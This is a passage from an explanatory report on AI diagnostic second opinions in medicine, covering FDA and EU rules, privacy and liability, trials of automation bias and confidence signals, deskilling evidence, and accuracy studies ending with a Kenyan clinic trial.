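The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some decision support for health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29, explains the four conditions for this exclusion:

- The software does not analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
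- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A ranked list of diagnoses based on the woman's symptoms and blood tests could meet the first three conditions. If the model also read her chest X-ray, the software would be a device. A single diagnosis or risk score fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

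The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by giving a plain-language account of how they built and tested the software, including the data and results. It also recommends that the output include relevant patient facts and point out missing or unexpected data. At the FDA's March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said that software based on a language model may qualify if it sufficiently enables this review. The official did not say whether the model's own written reasoning would be enough. That reasoning can be unreliable, so findings and guideline passages that the clinician can look up are a safer basis for review.

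The fourth condition concerns what a clinician can review before deciding. Software could meet it without saving the other 19 answers or the clinician's earlier view, so a hospital that wants them for an audit has to make its own arrangements to save them.

Software can also count as a device because it is used for urgent decisions. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice, and automation bias increases under time pressure. A tool intended for emergency patients with chest pain would probably be a device, while the same model might be exempt when it advises on a long-standing cough. A background check that raises a red warning could be a device or exempt. The FDA treats alarms for stroke or sepsis as devices, but the official said that other alerts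 may be exempt if the clinician has enough time to consider them. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change its policy. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks how device manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. The ideas under discussion include repeating the original tests at intervals and having clinicians review samples of the output. Another is for model developers to give the FDA confidential information that device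 manufacturers could refer to in their applications.

The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The director of its digital health center has said the goal is formal guidance (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

### The rules in the European Union

In the EU, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A general chatbot that a clinician uses for a difficult case may therefore fall outside the rules, although a diagnostic product built on the same model would not. Under the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or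 irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an independent body. One language-model tool, Prof. Valmed, has EU certification.

Medical devices that contain AI and need this outside assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act (2024/1689). Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically so that others can trace how they operated. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

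These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, changed the timetable. According to the European Parliament, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The later date may not apply to every hospital tool, because the AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone use. The European Commission can also limit the AI Act's requirements where medical device law already contains similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

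Even when the duties apply, a compliant log may not contain enough information to audit the woman's case. The AI Act does not explicitly require a medical system to save every sampled answer or what the clinician thought beforehand. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since patients often have years to bring a claim. A hospital that wants the full record needs to require it in its contract with the supplier.

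### Privacy

The most useful fields for an audit are also the most sensitive, because the full input is a copy of the patient's notes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, and an organization may not collect more data than it needs or keep them longer than necessary. These rules still cover the woman's record if her name is replaced with a code that someone can link to her.

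In the United States, a company that handles identifiable patient data for a hospital generally has to sign a contract under the health privacy law HIPAA. To make the data anonymous, HIPAA's standard checklist requires removing not just names but also most dates connected with a patient, such as the admission date.

Removing identifying details can also change the case. If the software deletes every date from the woman's notes, they may no longer show that her pain began the day after the flight. The hospital therefore has to save the text it sent as well as the original notes. It can keep the full record on its own system, restrict who may open it and require the supplier to delete its copy. Deletion matters more with perturbation tests, because the 60 runs in the example send the supplier 60 copies of her notes, in three versions.

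### Who is liable

A clinician who harms a patient is generally liable for negligence if their care fell below that of a reasonably competent colleague. A model's advice does not remove that responsibility. If the model had ranked muscle strain as the most likely diagnosis and the clinician had sent the woman home without considering her swollen calf, the model's agreement would be a poor defense, because the swelling was recorded in the notes.

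Overriding the model is not automatically negligent either. Suppose the clinician rejects embolism because a suitable blood test makes a clot very unlikely, and records that reason. The decision may have been reasonable even if the woman turns out to have a clot. Without a recorded reason, the same decision would be much harder to defend, since the record would contain only the warning and its dismissal.

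The record may therefore push clinicians to agree with the model, or to order a scan whenever its output includes a dangerous disease. It could also encourage unfair judgments in hindsight, because 20 replies may include a dozen conditions, and after a bad outcome one of them will often look like a missed warning. The record should show which diagnoses the clinician saw and how prominently they appeared, so that a court doesn't treat every sampled answer as a warning the clinician ignored.

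Hospitals and manufacturers can also be liable. A hospital may be at fault if it kept quoting 90% coverage after its own checks showed that coverage had fallen, or if it let an update into use without testing it. For manufacturers, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured patient who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut this presumption.

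## How clinicians respond to the opinion and its confidence signal

Clinicians can over-rely on a model's second opinion by following it when it is wrong, often because of automation bias. They can also under-rely on it by rejecting it when it is right and they are wrong. A hospital needs to know which error its clinicians are prone to, because measures that reduce one can increase the other.

### Why average accuracy hides both faults

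In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the clinician alone misjudges 200, the model misjudges 150 and their errors are uncorrelated. The model is therefore right in 170 of the cases the clinician gets wrong, and wrong in 120 of the cases the clinician gets right. Two clinicians with these error rates might respond to the model's opinions as follows.

| Response to the opinion | Clinician A | Clinician B |
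|---|---|---|
| Own errors corrected (of 170) | 85 | 25 |
| Right judgments abandoned (of 120) | 60 | 0 |
| Patients judged correctly (of 1,000) | 825 | 825 |

Both clinicians are right 82.5% of the time, slightly more often than without the model. But clinician A abandons half of the correct judgments that the model contradicts, and clinician B misses 145 chances to correct an error. A warning on doubtful opinions would help A, but B might see it as another reason to ignore the model. Someone who could always tell which of the two opinions was right would judge 970 patients correctly.

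Filling in this table requires knowing what the clinician thought before reading the opinion. Without that information, researchers can still study over-reliance by planting errors in the model's advice.

### Physicians given wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi's group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

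Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 73.3% with the planted errors and 84.9% without them, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the planted errors and 90.5% without them, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

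These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the first group were sound. If the three flawed vignettes account for the whole difference, the leading diagnosis was about 37 points less accurate on them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably even larger.

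Not all of this difference is automation bias. The comparison group had sound advice, which may have corrected some of its members' own errors. A physician who would have missed a diagnosis anyway, and still missed it after reading a wrong recommendation, lacked good advice but was not misled. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't separate the two effects. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced over-reliance, but the trained physicians still made errors.

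Experience seems to protect clinicians only partly from over-reliance. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

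*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no sign of physicians copying the chatbot. A classification program did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians assisted by the chatbot from those of physicians without it, and the groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The researchers call this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's content. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had largely ignored the chatbot, which could be under-reliance. A test for systematic differences across all notes could also miss the occasional patient whose physician followed a wrong assessment.

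### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A signal might help clinicians know when to look harder at an opinion if they can't easily spot a wrong one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For both groups, the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained planted errors.

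One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and each recommendation came with a numerical rating and a colored light. The trial's registration, reproduced by ClinicalTrials.Veeva, explains how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the color:

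- Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests.
- Orange means that it is above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green means that all three models state 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%, and it recommends muscle strain treatment for the woman with chest pain after a long flight. If the three models rate this recommendation at 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If they rate it at 95%, 90% and 85%, the average is 90% and the light is orange. A single rating of 99% rules out green, so most recommendations would probably get a red or orange light.

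The physicians who saw the reminder and the light scored 7.6 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. Qazi and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, and the reminder alone may have made physicians more careful. Separate tests would be useful because the reminder is one fixed line of text, while the light takes three further model runs for every opinion.

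Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average over six vignettes. The signal might raise scores on the three vignettes with flawed recommendations and lower them on the three with sound ones, if an orange or red light led physicians to reject good advice.

Planted errors may also be easier for the rating models to detect than natural ones. When researchers alter a recommendation, they move it away from what a model would normally write. But different models often make the same natural errors. If all three would misdiagnose the woman with a muscle strain, they will rate that diagnosis highly and the light won't be red.

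### When errors are rarer than in the trial

Half of the recommendations in the trial contained planted errors, which is probably far more than a hospital would accept from a model in use. The usefulness of a warning depends heavily on this share. Suppose a warning appears on 70% of wrong opinions and, by mistake, on 20% of sound ones. If *e* is the share of opinions that are wrong, then:

share of warnings that are right = 0.7e / (0.7e + 0.2(1 − e))

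The table applies this to 1,000 opinions.

| Outcome | Half of the opinions are wrong | A tenth are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong opinions with a warning | 350 | 70 |
| Sound opinions with a warning | 100 | 180 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 78% | 28% |
| Wrong opinions without a warning | 150 | 30 |
| Sound opinions without a warning | 400 | 720 |
| Share of opinions without a warning that are wrong | 27% | 4% |

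The warning distinguishes wrong opinions from sound ones equally well in both columns. But when only a tenth of the opinions are wrong, nearly three-quarters of the warnings are false alarms. For 78% of the warnings to be correct at that error rate, they would have to appear on only about 2% of sound opinions instead of 20%. Clinicians who see mostly false alarms may stop paying attention to the warnings, and doctors in the Kenyan clinics ignored some alerts that were correct.

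Opinions without a warning can still be wrong, and clinicians may check them less carefully because they weren't flagged. When 10% of all opinions are wrong, 4% of those without a warning are wrong.

The effect on patients also depends on the share of opinions that are wrong. Suppose clinicians accept every opinion that comes without a warning and decide alone when there is a warning. Deciding alone, they are right in 40% of the cases the model gets wrong and 85% of the cases it gets right. If half of the opinions are wrong, the warnings prevent 140 wrong diagnoses among the 1,000 patients and cause 15, compared with always following the model. If a tenth are wrong, the warnings prevent 28 wrong diagnoses and cause 27, a net gain of one correct diagnosis.

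The trial is therefore good evidence that a signal can change how physicians respond to bad advice, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how many diagnoses the signal would improve. Physicians who see an error in half their cases may also be more alert than they would be in a clinic where the model is usually right. Before showing a warning to clinicians, a hospital could test it on its own past cases and count how many warnings were right.

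### Wording and detail

The opinion's wording can also convey doubt. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, recruited 404 people to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For one group, half the replies expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but." Another group saw impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but." The researchers added the phrases at random, so doubt was no more common in wrong replies than in right ones.

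People who saw the system express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly than people who saw no expression of doubt. Their accuracy seems to have improved mainly because they accepted fewer wrong replies. Impersonal expressions of doubt had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

This experiment, too, had an unusually high share of errors. When a system is right on only half of a set of yes-or-no questions, ignoring it does no harm on average. If it were right nine times out of ten, the same random hedging could lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. This result therefore doesn't justify adding "I'm not sure" to every opinion in a hospital. The phrase has to appear mainly when the model is likely to be wrong, which requires a confidence score that discriminates well between right and wrong answers.

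One might expect people to be more careful if they can see exactly which part of an answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions. GPT-4o-mini had written the answers in advance, and half of them were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

- a bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer
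- a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty
- the answer with uncertain words shaded red

The word-level display made people agree with the model more often. The bar and the diagram did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People shown the diagram also did fewer internet searches and opened fewer of the links provided for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

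The diagram probably had this effect because people treated its uncertainty figures as a substitute for checking. In the woman's case, a clinician might see "swollen calf supports embolism: 10% uncertain" and feel no need to examine the calf again. The increase in agreement with the word-level display is harder to explain. Perhaps when only a few words are shaded, people assume the rest have been checked.

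The displays differed in the source of their scores as well as their level of detail, and this may have contributed to the results. The shading came from token probabilities, while the bar and the diagram used figures given in the model's output. Participants in both experiments were also unlikely to be able to answer the questions themselves, whereas a doctor can compare an opinion with their own knowledge and may respond to it differently.

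### Explanations for doctors and laypeople

Xu, a researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues compared these two groups directly in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. An image classifier diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Participants saw its diagnosis and confidence alone, or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V.

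Each of the 623 laypeople judged whether the moles in twelve images were melanomas. The classifier was right about ten of the twelve. The table shows how much the laypeople's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the classifier's diagnosis.

| What they saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Diagnosis with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

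The written explanation made laypeople follow the classifier more closely, whether it was right or wrong. Because the classifier was usually right, their average gain was larger with the explanation (7.7 points) than without it (4.8 points). By these figures, the explanation would improve average accuracy whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. But it also made each error more harmful, and someone who looked only at the averages would have recommended it without seeing this.

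The 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming a skin disease from the photograph alone, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. The classifier's diagnosis raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when doctors saw the diagnosis alone and 17.7 when they also saw the written explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong diagnoses had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, whichever explanation came with them.

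Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted the classifier's errors. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. Consistent with this, 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the classifier more than the doctors did.

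But doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the classifier's different wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy. The mammography readers had much more accuracy to lose, and even the most experienced did far worse when the suggestion was wrong. The skin experiment is therefore weak evidence that doctors would resist a wrong opinion about a patient they could have diagnosed correctly themselves.

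The result on timing has a similar problem. When doctors saw the diagnosis and written explanation before forming their own view, the share classed as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Doctors counted as deferential if they were right only when the classifier was. But a doctor who ignored the classifier and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases the classifier got wrong, and so would usually count as deferential too. Seeing the classifier's diagnosis before rather than after forming a view made no significant difference to doctors' final accuracy.

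The written explanation did have one benefit for doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with it (a correlation of 0.49) than without any AI (0.08). A doctor who knows when they may be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague.

In another experiment, step-by-step reasoning did help doctors reach the right diagnosis. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases with scans. Some worked without a model, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher among radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning than among those without a model (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the other two formats, a single diagnosis with little explanation (5.0 points) and a list of five ranked diagnoses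 (2.5 points), could be due to chance.

The poor result for the list matters because a second opinion usually comes as a list. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave that wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was correct. They did so in 25% to 31% of cases with the single diagnosis and in 30% with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering conditions not on it. If so, a prediction set could have the same effect. A set with muscle strain, pneumonia and a cracked rib might make the woman's clinician less likely to consider an embolism.

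But the formats also differed in accuracy. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases, while the top diagnosis on its list was right in only 13. The rates for following wrong advice therefore come from four cases for step-by-step reasoning and seven for the list, and the two sets may not have been equally hard. When the researchers kept only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They note that this also removed cases in which the model's support made a larger difference.

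### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a model may also lose skills they no longer practice, which could harm patients when the model is unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centers that had introduced such software. According to Scientific American, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell to 22.4% in colonoscopies they performed without it. The Hospitalist reports that all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the fall was larger at centers that had started with higher detection rates.

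The study was observational, so something other than the software may explain the fall. Once the software was available, doctors may have used it more for some kinds of patients than others, which would have changed the mix of patients examined without it. The larger fall at centers with high starting rates could be partly due to chance, because unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

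Even a real fall might not mean that doctors had become worse overall. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practice that part less and focus more on other parts. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the tool off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

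A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. It was 36.3% afterwards, which did not differ from their starting rate after adjustment.

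This result weakens the case for a general loss of skill but does not rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the software was removed. The Norwegian doctors stopped using the software entirely, while the Polish doctors worked with and without it in the same months. The Polish fall may therefore reflect less attention during unaided examinations more than a lasting loss of ability.

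Neither study tested diagnostic reasoning, which differs from searching a video for polyps. A hospital could check its own records for a loss of this skill if they include what clinicians thought before seeing the model's opinion. Detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 75% would take about 1,100 cases with confirmed diagnoses in each period being compared.

### Weighing the remedies

The most widely recommended remedy for over-reliance is for clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the model's opinion. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports this as a suggestion from the skin study, with the AI then pointing out other conditions to consider. There is little direct evidence that this reduces over-reliance among doctors, given the problems with how that study measured deference. But it keeps clinicians practicing unaided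 diagnosis, and hospitals can use the recorded judgments to measure over-reliance, under-reliance and loss of skill.

However, physicians who commit to an answer first could under-rely on the model. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first still improved after reading the model's reply.

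A saved judgment also allows a more selective warning. The software could ask the clinician to look again only when their saved judgment differs from the model's, instead of flagging opinions that seem doubtful. In the example with 1,000 patients and a yes-or-no question, the two would differ 290 times, and the clinician would be wrong in 170 of those cases (59%). The prompt would be worth heeding far more often than a warning that is right 28% of the time, and it needs no confidence score. However, it would not appear when both are wrong.

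The prompt should be a request to re-examine the evidence and should not imply that the model is right, because the clinician is right in the other 120 disagreements.

Training is the remedy with the least direct evidence. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a summary of a talk on this research, credits structured training with significant gains in accuracy but adds that physicians remain vulnerable when the model is wrong. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 participants had received training, so comparing them can't show its effect. Measuring that effect would require a trial that randomly assigned physicians to training or no training, then gave both groups the same mix of correct and incorrect advice.

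Training also leaves some causes of automation bias in place. The registration of the traffic-light trial lists time pressure, fatigue and the feeling that someone or something else shares the responsibility. A course might still help if it included practice with wrong opinions from the model. These should be about as rare as they are in the clinic, because physicians who practice on cases where half the advice is wrong may learn to distrust a model that is usually right.

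## Results in real cases and in clinics

The trials with planted errors used written vignettes. Other studies have tested whether a model stays accurate on real patients' records, and whether patients do better when their clinicians can see its opinion. The evidence on accuracy is much stronger than the evidence on patients' health.

### Second opinions on emergency records

The most direct comparison with human second opinions comes from an emergency department in Boston. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior internal medicine physicians the records of 76 patients at three stages: triage by a nurse, assessment by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and each physician listed up to five diagnoses, and two other physicians graded the lists without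 knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information. At admission, it led the better physician by only two patients. The sample is small, so the 95% interval around the model's 67.1% runs from about 56% to 77%.

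These totals don't show how many of a physician's errors the model would have caught. At triage, Physician 1 missed 34 diagnoses and the model missed 25. If the physician also missed all 25, the model caught 9 of the physician's 34 misses. If they never missed the same diagnosis, it caught all 34.

The model's opinions were not fully independent of the treating staff's either. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), a preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, lists what each record contained. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later ones included the emergency physician's reasoning and the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. The model and the two comparison physicians could all have taken the right diagnosis from these notes, which may partly explain why their scores were closer together at admission.

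The researchers chose patients at random, but only from those admitted to general medicine or intensive care. The woman who had chest pain after a long flight would not have been in the sample if a clinician had suspected muscle strain and sent her home. Yet a second opinion could matter most for patients like her.

The article gives no confidence bound for the lists and describes no perturbation tests. At admission, the 95% interval for the share of o1's lists that included the right diagnosis or a very close one was about 71% to 89%, so lists of five diagnoses from this model would probably have missed a 90% target.

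In a separate experiment with 18 teaching cases, an early version of o1, o1-preview, typically listed 92% of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. This was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians listed. Both versions of o1 date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Outside experts and the researchers have warned against reading too much into the result. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions" because the task was to list diagnoses, not to manage patients in real time. In Narang's *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026), Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, said that the model's accuracy holds up on real clinical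 data, but "that does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care."

### Microsoft's simulated consultations

In the Boston study, the model worked with what the staff had recorded, whereas a doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft built its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to make these decisions too. Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* reports that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts who choose each question or test and revise their working diagnoses as the answers arrive. *Science* published the results on October 22, 2026.

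IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On 325 emergency cases from a research database, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO chose would have cost an estimated one-half to one-third as much as those the physicians chose.

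The large gap on the journal cases partly reflects who was compared. Journals publish such cases because they are unusual, and a general physician who met one in practice would probably refer the patient to a specialist. The emergency cases are closer to everyday work, but they were simulated too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier preprint by Microsoft's researchers, describes a "Gatekeeper," a language model that holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the file doesn't contain the result of a requested test, the Gatekeeper can write one that is consistent with the case. For example, if the woman's file had no blood test for clots and MAI-DxO ordered one, the Gatekeeper could supply a result that fits an embolism, while a real test might have been ambiguous or misleading.

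The reference diagnoses were also imperfect. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), the 325 test cases came from 488 emergency records. Clinicians reviewed 71 of those records and corrected the diagnosis in 13 (18%). If errors were as common in the unreviewed records, a system that was always right would still have been marked wrong on about 18% of them. The set left out patients who went straight to intensive care and included only cases with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis.

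Press accounts of the study cover accuracy and cost but include no confidence bound or perturbation test. The study tested the system working alone, so it can't show what a clinician would do with the system's conclusions. Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital in which patients will interact directly with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians.

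### Faster but no more accurate in rheumatology

A model that does well alone may add little when doctors use it. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomized trial of Prof. Valmed, the language-model tool with EU certification. Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists. Half used the tool and half used their normal resources to diagnose three written cases of uncommon diseases, taken from published reports.

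The physicians with Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for the control group. Their leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the control group. At least one of their three diagnoses was right in 49.2% of cases, compared with 39.2% for the control group, but this last difference could easily be due to chance.

The physicians who received the tool were right only 22% of the time before they consulted it, so it still seems to have helped them about as much as a conventional search helped the control group, in less than half the time. But their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, which widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 to 24 percentage points.

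Prof. Valmed alone was right in 33.3% of cases, the same share as the physicians who used it. That would be expected if many of them simply adopted its answer, and Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance. The physicians may therefore have saved some of their time by not checking the tool's answers. The trial used only three cases, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the tool would be across rheumatology.

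MedPage Today reports how confident the physicians said they were but mentions no confidence bound from the tool or perturbation test. A bound might have helped, because a physician who knew that the tool's leading diagnosis was right in only a third of comparable cases would have had less reason to become more confident.

### A randomized trial in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult, which runs checks in the background at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi, has been tested with real patients on a much larger scale. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in mid-2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

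The tool ran on GPT-4o, returned a green, yellow or red signal, and cost an average of four US cents per patient. Clinical officers in the control group used the same record system with the tool switched off.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

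In the trial, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the adjusted odds of failure were lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

### Why the adjusted estimate points the other way

The raw odds ratio is (102/4,591)/(94/4,560), or 1.08. The adjusted figure accounts for which facility a patient visited and which clinical officer they saw. This matters because the two groups were split differently between facilities. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585.

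This can reverse a comparison, as in an invented example with two clinics. Clinic A has sicker patients, and most of its clinicians have the tool.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall because three-quarters of its patients come from the clinic with more failures. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion. A similar distortion probably affected the trial, so the adjusted estimate is more reliable.

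The result still depends on a statistical model, and differences between individual clinical officers may also have contributed to it. Agweyu and colleagues found that the estimates for 14 of the 16 facilities favored the tool. This is weaker support than it seems, because their method pulls each facility's estimate toward the overall average.

### What so few failures can show

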